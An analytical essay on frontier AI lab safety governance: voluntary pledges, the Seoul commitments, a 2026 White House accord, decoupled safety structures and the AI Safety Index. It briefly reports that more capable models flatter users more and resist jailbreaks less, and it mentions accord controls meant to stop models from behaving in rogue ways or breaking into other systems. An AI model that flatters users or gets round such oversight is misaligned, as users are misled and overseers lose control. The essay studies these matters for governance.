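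It is less clear whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because one source said nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20%. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total. The total could have been spread evenly at 5 units a year, or given as one or two units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On that last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 and still kept its promise.

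Growth makes the percentage harder to interpret. If the company's capacity had risen to 500 units, 5 units would have been only 1% of it. Outsiders could not have worked this out from the announcement, and they learned that something was wrong only because insiders talked. The insiders told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their equity.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check this last promise themselves by looking for the framework on each company's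 website.

The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish frameworks. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before Seoul. The five companies with new frameworks might have written them anyway, but it is unlikely that they all finished at about the same time by chance.

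Others were late. Mistral, a French signatory, had published no framework by the summit. xAI had published only a draft, missed its own three-month target for finishing it, and released the final version in August 2025. The deadline applied only to publication, so a company could meet it with a thin framework.

The Seoul companies had also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but with no deadline, and this commitment has caused more argument. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the month of the summit and announced that it had rated the model medium risk or lower. It published the detailed results about three months later. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the first model card for it, a short document on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. A group of 60 British parliamentarians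 later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. There would have been little to dispute if the commitments had required a report on the day of any public release, experimental or not.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the text has fewer than 400 words.

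Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
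- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord set no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. According to Stan's *'This is a start'* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's leaders and some officials helped build support or shape the text. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

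Outsiders can learn little about any one company from its signature on the accord. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, accepted the same text as executives who have made no such call. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the pact as only "a start". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Similarly, in Spence's example, an employer learns nothing from a diploma when everyone buys the same cheap education.

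The government has since put some pressure on the companies. In October, a new federal task force on AI told them to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force then adopted a charter, which gave it until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force also set up a working group on the accord and planned a system for labs to report incidents, but discussed no new laws or rules.

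On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed the first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
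| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

There was no record of compliance to judge when the White House announced these deadlines. The dates are still an improvement, because a journalist can ask each company in January 2027 who its auditor is. But the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last promise is the weakest because the companies only "aim" to have the committee meet, in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word.

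### The case for and against voluntary promises

Wildeford argues that promises are a normal early stage of regulation. Regulators have trouble writing good rules for a technology they don't yet understand, and a bad rule can do lasting damage. If companies try a practice voluntarily first, lawmakers can see whether it works. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and federal rules were later based on those practices.

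Voluntary promises about AI may also be turning into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies had promised something very similar in Seoul, though lawmakers might have passed the act without that promise. According to the 2026 accord, its steps may later become law.

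A promise can also acquire legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers red-team their models, a plaintiff could use that against one that doesn't. Liability may matter more than reputation, since it did much more to improve the market in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. The risk of liability could also give companies a reason to keep their joint promises modest, since ambitious ones might raise the standard courts apply to all of them.

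The main argument against relying on promises is that a company can withdraw them when keeping them becomes a disadvantage. Wildeford's example is Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He accepts that the change may have been right. Competition makes companies more likely to withdraw promises, even ones they would all prefer everyone kept, because a company that keeps a burdensome promise can lose ground to one that doesn't.

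The same thing seems to have happened to promises about catastrophic risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers a review for the Future of Life Institute, which publishes a safety index of AI companies. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic (which revised its Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Readers can discount the reviewers' view of how much the changes matter, but they can check whether the wording changed by comparing the old and new policies.

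These withdrawals are informative because they came as models grew more powerful and the commitments became more likely to restrict what companies could do. A company gives up nothing by keeping a pause commitment while its models are far below the threshold, so outsiders learn little from its compliance during that time.

Promises can also do harm by making people complacent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Lawmakers who believe companies are already dealing with a problem may put off a law. Wildeford doubts that AI leaves as much time for trial and error as aviation did.

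### What makes a promise informative

Suppose a careless lab has promised chips to safety research. It would gain 100 by moving them to a product, but would lose 150 in trust and contracts if outsiders could show that it had broken its word. If the chance of that is one in three, the expected loss is 50, and the lab moves the chips. If a named checker raises the chance to nine in ten, the expected loss is 135, and the lab does better to keep the promise. It would do better still never to make the promise, unless making it earned enough goodwill. So when another lab does make a promise that will be checked this way, outsiders learn something about how careful that lab is.

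Outsiders are more likely to be able to prove that a company broke a promise if the promise includes a date and a number. Without them, the company can always say that it is still working on it or that it counts differently. Naming someone to check the promise makes it more likely that anyone will, and a penalty for breaking it gives the company something to lose besides its reputation. The four promises compare as follows.

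| Promise | Date | Number | Named checker | Stated cost of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's compute pledge, 2023 | Four years, with no steps on the way | 20%, with no agreed way to count it | None | None |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework, 2024 | The Paris summit | One document | None, but anyone can look | None |
| White House Accord, with the dates added in December 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None yet; each company is to hire an auditor | None |

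Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also suggest that each company report, six months after signing, what it has done and whether it would have done the same without the commitment.

OpenAI could have made its pledge far more informative with a few extra lines. It could have promised that by July 2024 the team would have used at least 5% of a year's computing capacity at the July 2023 level. It could also have named an accounting firm to publish the figure a month later and agreed to pay a fixed sum to outside safety researchers if it fell short. A lab that meant to give the team only 1% would have had good reason to refuse these terms.

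A careful lab might also hesitate to accept such terms. Its researchers could find after six months that they need better ideas more than chips, and the lab would then have to waste computing power or pay the penalty. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a lab that accepts the terms than from one that refuses them.

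## Formal safety structures and whether they govern decisions

A company can give particular people the job of keeping its safety promises. It can write a safety framework (a policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities), appoint an officer to enforce it, set up a safety committee and ask the board of directors to supervise them all. The White House Accord asks its signatories for several such bodies. Outsiders can usually confirm that a committee exists and find out who sits on it, but it is much harder for them to learn whether it has ever changed a decision.

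### Why organisations adopt structures they don't use

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of how an organisation's formal structure can differ from its actual work. They argued that organisations set up many offices and procedures because people around them consider these proper, whether or not anyone has shown that they improve the work. Conforming gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings it resources and makes it more likely to survive. Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs about what is proper "myths", though a myth in their sense may be true. Their examples of such structures include personnel departments, research units, and programmes for safety and pollution.

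Structures adopted for this reason often interfere with daily work. A general rule rarely fits every case, and rules borrowed from different sources can contradict each other. Enforcing them all strictly would mostly expose the organisation's inconsistencies to the public. So organisations keep the structures but shield daily work from them, a practice called decoupling. Managers inspect little, state goals vaguely and let staff settle practical problems informally. They also measure activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

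The arrangement lasts because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, conclude from this that a decoupled organisation will do its best to avoid scrutiny, or at least control it.

Meyer and Rowan expected the gap between formal structures and actual work to be small where customers can easily judge the output and large where they can't, as in schools. A frontier lab has both kinds of output. Customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, so product managers need to know what their engineers are doing. Nobody can observe a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, so a lab's safety structures could gradually stop influencing its work without any customer noticing.

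### Evidence from company boards

The theory grew out of qualitative research in schools. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, tested it on a larger scale with share buybacks. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, investors were pressing large US corporations to show that managers served shareholders. Some corporations responded with a buyback plan, a written policy authorising the company to repurchase a certain number of its own shares. The plans didn't specify when the company would buy, so a company could announce a plan and then buy few or none of the shares.

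Westphal and Zajac compared companies' plans with the companies' actions over six years. Decoupling, or failing to carry out a plan, was more likely where top executives had power over the board. It was also more likely where a company's leaders had reason to know, from their own experience or ties to other firms, that they could do it without consequences.

Investors did not seem to recognize when companies adopted policies only for show. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) studied more than 400 corporations over ten years. Many had adopted long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to align a chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. The stock market reacted well to the plans even when companies did not put them into effect, and adopting one made more substantive reforms less likely. People judging an AI lab's safety committee often have less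 information than these investors, who had their own money at stake, and less to lose from a mistake, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

The analogy is imperfect because an incentive plan threatens an executive's own pay, which gives him a personal reason to evade it, whereas a lab's leaders would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. But a safety committee that can stop a launch also threatens their freedom to run the company, and Westphal and Zajac attribute the buyback results largely to executives protecting that freedom.

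### How safety frameworks spread

Sociologists call the tendency of organisations in one field to become alike isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, described three processes behind it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain them as follows:

- Coercive pressure comes from someone with power over the organisation, such as a government, or a customer who buys only from certified suppliers.
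- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Organisations that don't know what to do copy others that seem successful or influential.
- Normative pressure comes from ideas about proper conduct, which members of a profession learn in training and carry from one employer to another.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. OpenAI was among the early ones, and five more published theirs around the Seoul deadline of February 2025. The twelve also include the chip designer Nvidia and the smaller developers Cohere, Magic and Naver.

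Imitation probably explains most of what the frameworks look like. In 2023 nobody knew how to manage the risks of models that did not yet exist. Organisations copy each other under that sort of uncertainty, and Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Government pressure better explains the timing, since so many frameworks appeared around one deadline. That pressure was mild at first, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* names six companies that had promised a framework but not published one.

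The pressure has since become more clearly coercive. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must submit a framework to regulators. Professional norms may also have played a part. SaferAI, which carried out the scoring study, also helped G42 write its framework.

Companies facing the same danger may also have arrived at the same good solution, but that does not easily explain why their frameworks cluster around the Seoul deadline. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that older theories attributed similarity between organisations to this kind of shared solution, and that researchers still disagree about how to measure convergence.

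Companies can be harder to tell apart when they adopt the same formal safety structures. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code that the US chemical industry's trade association introduced in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The association required its roughly 180 members to adopt the code, which listed more than 100 management practices.

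Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. The code also required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox argue that, without a shared code, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Such a code can instead act as a "smoke screen" for companies that make little effort. After comparing members with non-members, they concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. They contrast the chemical industry's association with its counterpart in nuclear power, which twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

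### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI's study measures how much of a working safety structure the twelve companies have put in writing. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process, and each of the four areas counts equally. The researchers scored every framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two people did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

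Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing text on each criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to the benchmark requiring things no AI company has thought of.

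The widest gap between typical and best practice is in governance, where the median is 20% and the best available text would earn 75%.

| What the framework should describe | Low scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A risk committee of managers | 9 of 12 companies at 0% | G42, 90% |
| An executive responsible for risk | 8 of 12 at 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Internal audit | 7 of 12 at 0% | Microsoft, 50% |
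| Risk culture | 8 of 12 at 10% or lower | Nvidia, 75% |

The study grades the text of companies' frameworks, so it cannot show whether G42's committee meets or whether Nvidia's engineers care about risk. Nvidia received its 75% for describing how staff build awareness of risk into their daily work, in a framework that scored only 16% overall. The eight low scores for risk culture likewise mean only that those companies wrote little about it.

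xAI shows how far a lab's conduct can differ from its written policies. It scored 50% for risk culture, the same as Anthropic. Yet in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained the thresholds. Outsiders don't know why xAI removed them, and could spot the change only because xAI had published the draft.

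The top two scores went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which adopted frameworks early. This fits the finding in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) that early adopters of these incentive plans were more likely to use them in earnest, while later adopters were more likely to be seeking legitimacy. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also had longer to improve the wording of their frameworks. Ratings that count other evidence can rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study.

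### Following the rules without reducing the risk

A lab's staff may follow its framework to the letter and still not make a catastrophe less likely, because the framework may require the wrong things. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap between means and ends from the gap between policy and practice, and argue that the first has become more common and more consequential. As outsiders demand more accountability, organisations find it harder to ignore their own policies, but nobody may know whether the policies work.

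A safety framework may require an AI lab to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Even if the lab runs the test honestly, whether a good result means the public is safe depends on how well the test predicts what a determined attacker could do. In SaferAI's study, no company showed in its framework that its safeguards against misuse would be good enough to meet its own thresholds.

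Formal rules can even make a company's information about risk less accurate. Under Anthropic's original policy, finding that a model had crossed a higher capability threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Anthropic later argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. A company with that incentive could follow every written procedure and still misjudge the risk.

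Bromley and Powell expect organisations with this problem to become more complex, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. These revisions could be a symptom of the problem, but Williams and Freund welcome them, since a policy written for the models of 2023 would not suit later ones.

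If managers ignore a safety framework whenever it threatens a launch date, the lab has a poor safety culture. If they follow a framework that doesn't work, they may be very careful but mistaken about what reduces the risk. An outsider who hears that a lab's safeguards failed needs to find out which of these happened before judging its culture.

### How a form can become real

A safety structure that a company adopts for show may later gain real influence. The company has to hire someone to run it, and that person will want the job to matter. She attends meetings, hires staff and becomes someone others expect to consult. Employees also gain a rule to cite. In the invented release meeting, the tester who wants two more weeks has only her own judgement to cite against a customer's deadline. If a published framework requires staff to resolve unexpected results before release, the head of product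 has to argue against company policy.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe evidence for this from US employment law. Edelman (1992) found that equal-opportunity laws led organisations to change their structures first and their practices afterwards, even though they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Meyer and Rowan also thought that employees who publicly support a structure often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

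Formal structures don't always change how decisions are made. Westphal and Zajac cite a study of a small liberal arts college whose affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving the college's discretion over hiring and promotion. The officer had standing and a rule to cite, but used them to protect the college's existing practices.

Outside pressure seems to help. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King looks back on his research, reports that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care moved towards third-party checks too. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by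 pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

California's fines now put some of that pressure behind AI frameworks. A fine of $1 million is small for a frontier developer, though a public finding that it broke its own safety policy might hurt it much more through lost contracts and trust. A framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" is hard to violate, and courts and regulators have yet to settle what counts as a violation.

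### Tests of decoupling

Outsiders can look for decoupling by asking a few questions about any safety committee, officer or board:

- Has it ever delayed a release, or made the company change one?
- Who can overrule it, and would anyone outside find out?
- Does it have its own budget and staff?
- Did managers consult it before they made the decision or afterwards?

A short record without delays is only weak evidence that a safety committee is decoupled from release decisions. If a working committee delays one release in ten, it would still go ten releases without a delay about 35% of the time. If a decoupled committee never delays a release, that run is nearly three times as likely under it as under a working committee. After thirty releases without a delay, the ratio is about 24. Even then, engineers may have fixed problems early because they knew the committee would object, so a list of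 the changes it demanded would be more informative than a count of delays.

The power to overrule matters most when safety and profit conflict. A committee that reports to the head of product can do little if that person wants to launch. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how crewed spaceflight organisations changed their management structures to give lower-level staff more power to veto decisions when they notice problems. It also warns that internal audits of AI easily become "safety-washing". The buyback research gives outsiders one factor they can partly check from public information, which is how independent the board is of the chief executive.

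A committee's budget and staff determine what it can know. Without its own testers, it has to rely on summaries written by the people whose work it is judging. Whether it can affect the outcome depends on when the company consults it. If the company has already announced a launch date and briefed customers, the members of a committee that meets the day before launch know that an objection would be very disruptive. Dated minutes would show whether the committee was consulted early enough to matter, but companies seldom publish them.

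A company can fail these tests without acting in bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled their policies from their practices in different ways and for different reasons. A lab's leaders may intend to ignore a committee, or its teams may be growing so fast that they forget to consult it. In either case the committee does not govern the decision, but the second problem is easier to fix.

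### The tests applied to Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is among the best-documented frameworks, and Williams and Freund describe its February 2026 version in detail. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

| Question | What outsiders can see |
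|---|---|
| Has the policy changed what the company did? | Yes. Anthropic put considerable effort into building a set of safeguards that an earlier version required |
| Who can overrule it? | The company can rewrite the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on a comparison with competitors |
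| Is there a guaranteed budget or staff? | No. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum for the policy's safety goals |
| Does the board approve models before release? | The policy has no general rule requiring it, and Williams and Freund suggest one for models above a certain capability level |

The most encouraging evidence that the policy governs decisions is that engineers built expensive safeguards, though the company may have wanted them for other reasons, such as protecting its models from theft. The officer's power is less clear. SaferAI's researchers, who graded the previous version of the policy, could not tell whether the officer makes decisions about risk or only advises and challenges the people who do.

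Anthropic's commitment to pause is the hardest case to interpret. Earlier versions of the policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever stop. The company could have left the commitment in the policy and worked around it, helped by a footnote that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors pressed ahead without equivalent ones. Instead, Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026 and published its reasons, along with a list of non-binding safety goals.

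Meyer and Rowan had considered both moves, admitting that a structure doesn't fit the work and promising to reform. They expected an organisation to lose legitimacy either way, which is why they thought organisations would usually prefer to decouple. Anthropic did lose some legitimacy, as Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in its commitments because of the change.

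## Safety ratings and what happens when companies aim at them

Few people have time to read every lab's policies, test reports and press coverage. Raters read this material for them and condense it into a grade. The grade also gives companies a target, and companies can raise it in some ways that do not make them any more careful.

### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, and a new edition appears about twice a year. One of its stated purposes is "creating reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

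For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether independent experts could test a model before its release. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published. The staff added news reports and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They also sent each company 35 questions on matters companies seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules and ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

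Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
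|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
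| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Index appears to round scores down when it assigns overall letter grades. xAI's 0.65 is just short of the 0.7 value of a D-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+, although one passage of the Index gives OpenAI that grade. A single reviewer could have changed either company's letter grade, so the scores are more informative than the letters.

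### What the grades can show

Governance and Accountability is the domain closest to safety culture. Its four indicators cover a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes, how good that policy is, and how it has treated staff who raised concerns. The institute scored the quality of the policies on 29 items, most of them from international standards. Anthropic got 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company got more than 1.0.

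Those four scores are close together, but the companies' grades for the whole domain range from B to D+. One reason is that the reviewers also considered what had become public about the companies' conduct. They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. The Index can therefore reflect conduct only if somebody has revealed it. A company that punishes critics and keeps them quiet could get a better grade than one whose critics talk to journalists.

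All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking cases of retaliation. The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some companies may collect such figures privately.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it difficult to tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure, and accepts that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. In the invented release meeting, the Index could record that the tester had a channel for complaints, but not whether she dared to use it.

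The survey gives outsiders some information they would otherwise lack. For example, OpenAI disclosed an unflattering fact about its conduct, that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A company that skips the survey avoids such admissions, although it may lose marks for not answering. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition after it stopped answering the survey, but its product failures also counted against it, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from not answering.

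Mistral objected to its F, telling Axios that the Index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about benchmarks that test a model without those controls. But it does not explain the F for governance, because a company can publish a whistleblowing policy however it distributes its models.

### One company, two ratings

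*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored companies' written safety policies, included a criterion on whether staff can speak up. xAI did far better than OpenAI on that criterion but far worse in the Index.

| Rating | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speak-up commitments, framework study | 75% | 25% |
| Quality of whistleblowing policy, Index | 1.0 out of 10 | 5.4 out of 10 |
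| All criteria, framework study | 16% | 33% |
| Overall grade, Index | F | C |

The difference arises mainly because the graders in the framework study read only each company's framework. In two relevant sentences of the framework it published that August, xAI (2025) promised that employees could anonymously report breaches of the framework "with protections from retaliation" and said they were protected when warning government agencies about imminent threats to the public. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but contained no commitment against retaliation. OpenAI had made that commitment in a separate document, which counted in the Index but not in the framework study.

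The institute's staff looked for much more detail, such as who receives a report and how soon they must reply. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, so the staff relied on the company's answers to the previous survey. They gave xAI zero for protecting people who report breaches of a safety framework, even though its own framework had promised that protection. They may have missed the promise, or thought it had too little detail to count.

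Both ratings put xAI in the lower half overall, so they differ less than the 75% and the F suggest. But a company in xAI's position could truthfully advertise the 75% and leave out the rest. Neither rating shows what happened to any xAI employee who raised a concern.

### Why aiming at a measure spoils it

Discussing British monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

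The psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) argued more broadly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. School test scores can indicate how much pupils have learned under normal teaching, but when teachers coach pupils for the test, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse. Anthropic saw similar pressure in the capability thresholds of its old policy.

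In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained how rewarding a measure can damage the activity itself. In their model, a worker divides his attention between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for his attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the measured task.

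Suppose a lab's safety team splits ten working days a month between writing policies and reports and investigating odd test results, and raters see only the writing. The first day on either task is worth 10 to the lab, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, so the lab spends five days on each. A rating then adds a reward of good publicity for each day of writing. Suppose also that each day of writing reduces the risk to the public by 1 and each day of investigating reduces it by 3.

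| Reward per day of writing | Days writing | Days investigating | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the largest reward, the lab produces twice as much for raters to read and does half as much to protect the public.

This result depends on the team having only ten days. If a reward of 4 also led the lab to pay for fourteen days, the team would spend nine on writing and five on investigating, and the reduction in risk would rise to 24. The result also depends on the two tasks competing for the team's time. If nobody could write a convincing report without investigating first, rewarding the report would encourage investigation too.

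### Evidence from AI benchmarks

A lab can sometimes improve a safety score just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this effect in 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge into a capability score, then measured how closely safety benchmark results followed that score across the models. A correlation of 100% would mean that a safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score.

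The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. The mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate with each other about as strongly. Around half of the safety benchmarks mainly tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

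On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon, and were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A good result on one of these tests is harder to explain by capability alone.

These figures describe models from 2024, and the correlations may have changed since. A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something valuable, because users benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods. But a careless lab would have got the same improvement by making its model more capable, so the improvement is not evidence of care. The Index uses several collections of benchmarks in its Current Harms domain, and its reviewers cautioned that these are incomplete measures.

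Labs can also choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena mostly measures which answers people prefer, but a lab could game a safety test in the same way.

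To see how much such a choice could help, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, which had performed about equally well in the researchers' own tests, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that gives little reason to doubt the test with identical models.

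The identical entries' scores each had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, a lab that entered 27 identical models and published the best score would overstate its model by about 20 points on average. Real versions differ, so part of the higher score would come from picking a better model, but readers could not tell how much.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety test. If an unsafe version has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, a lab that tries ten such versions has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass.

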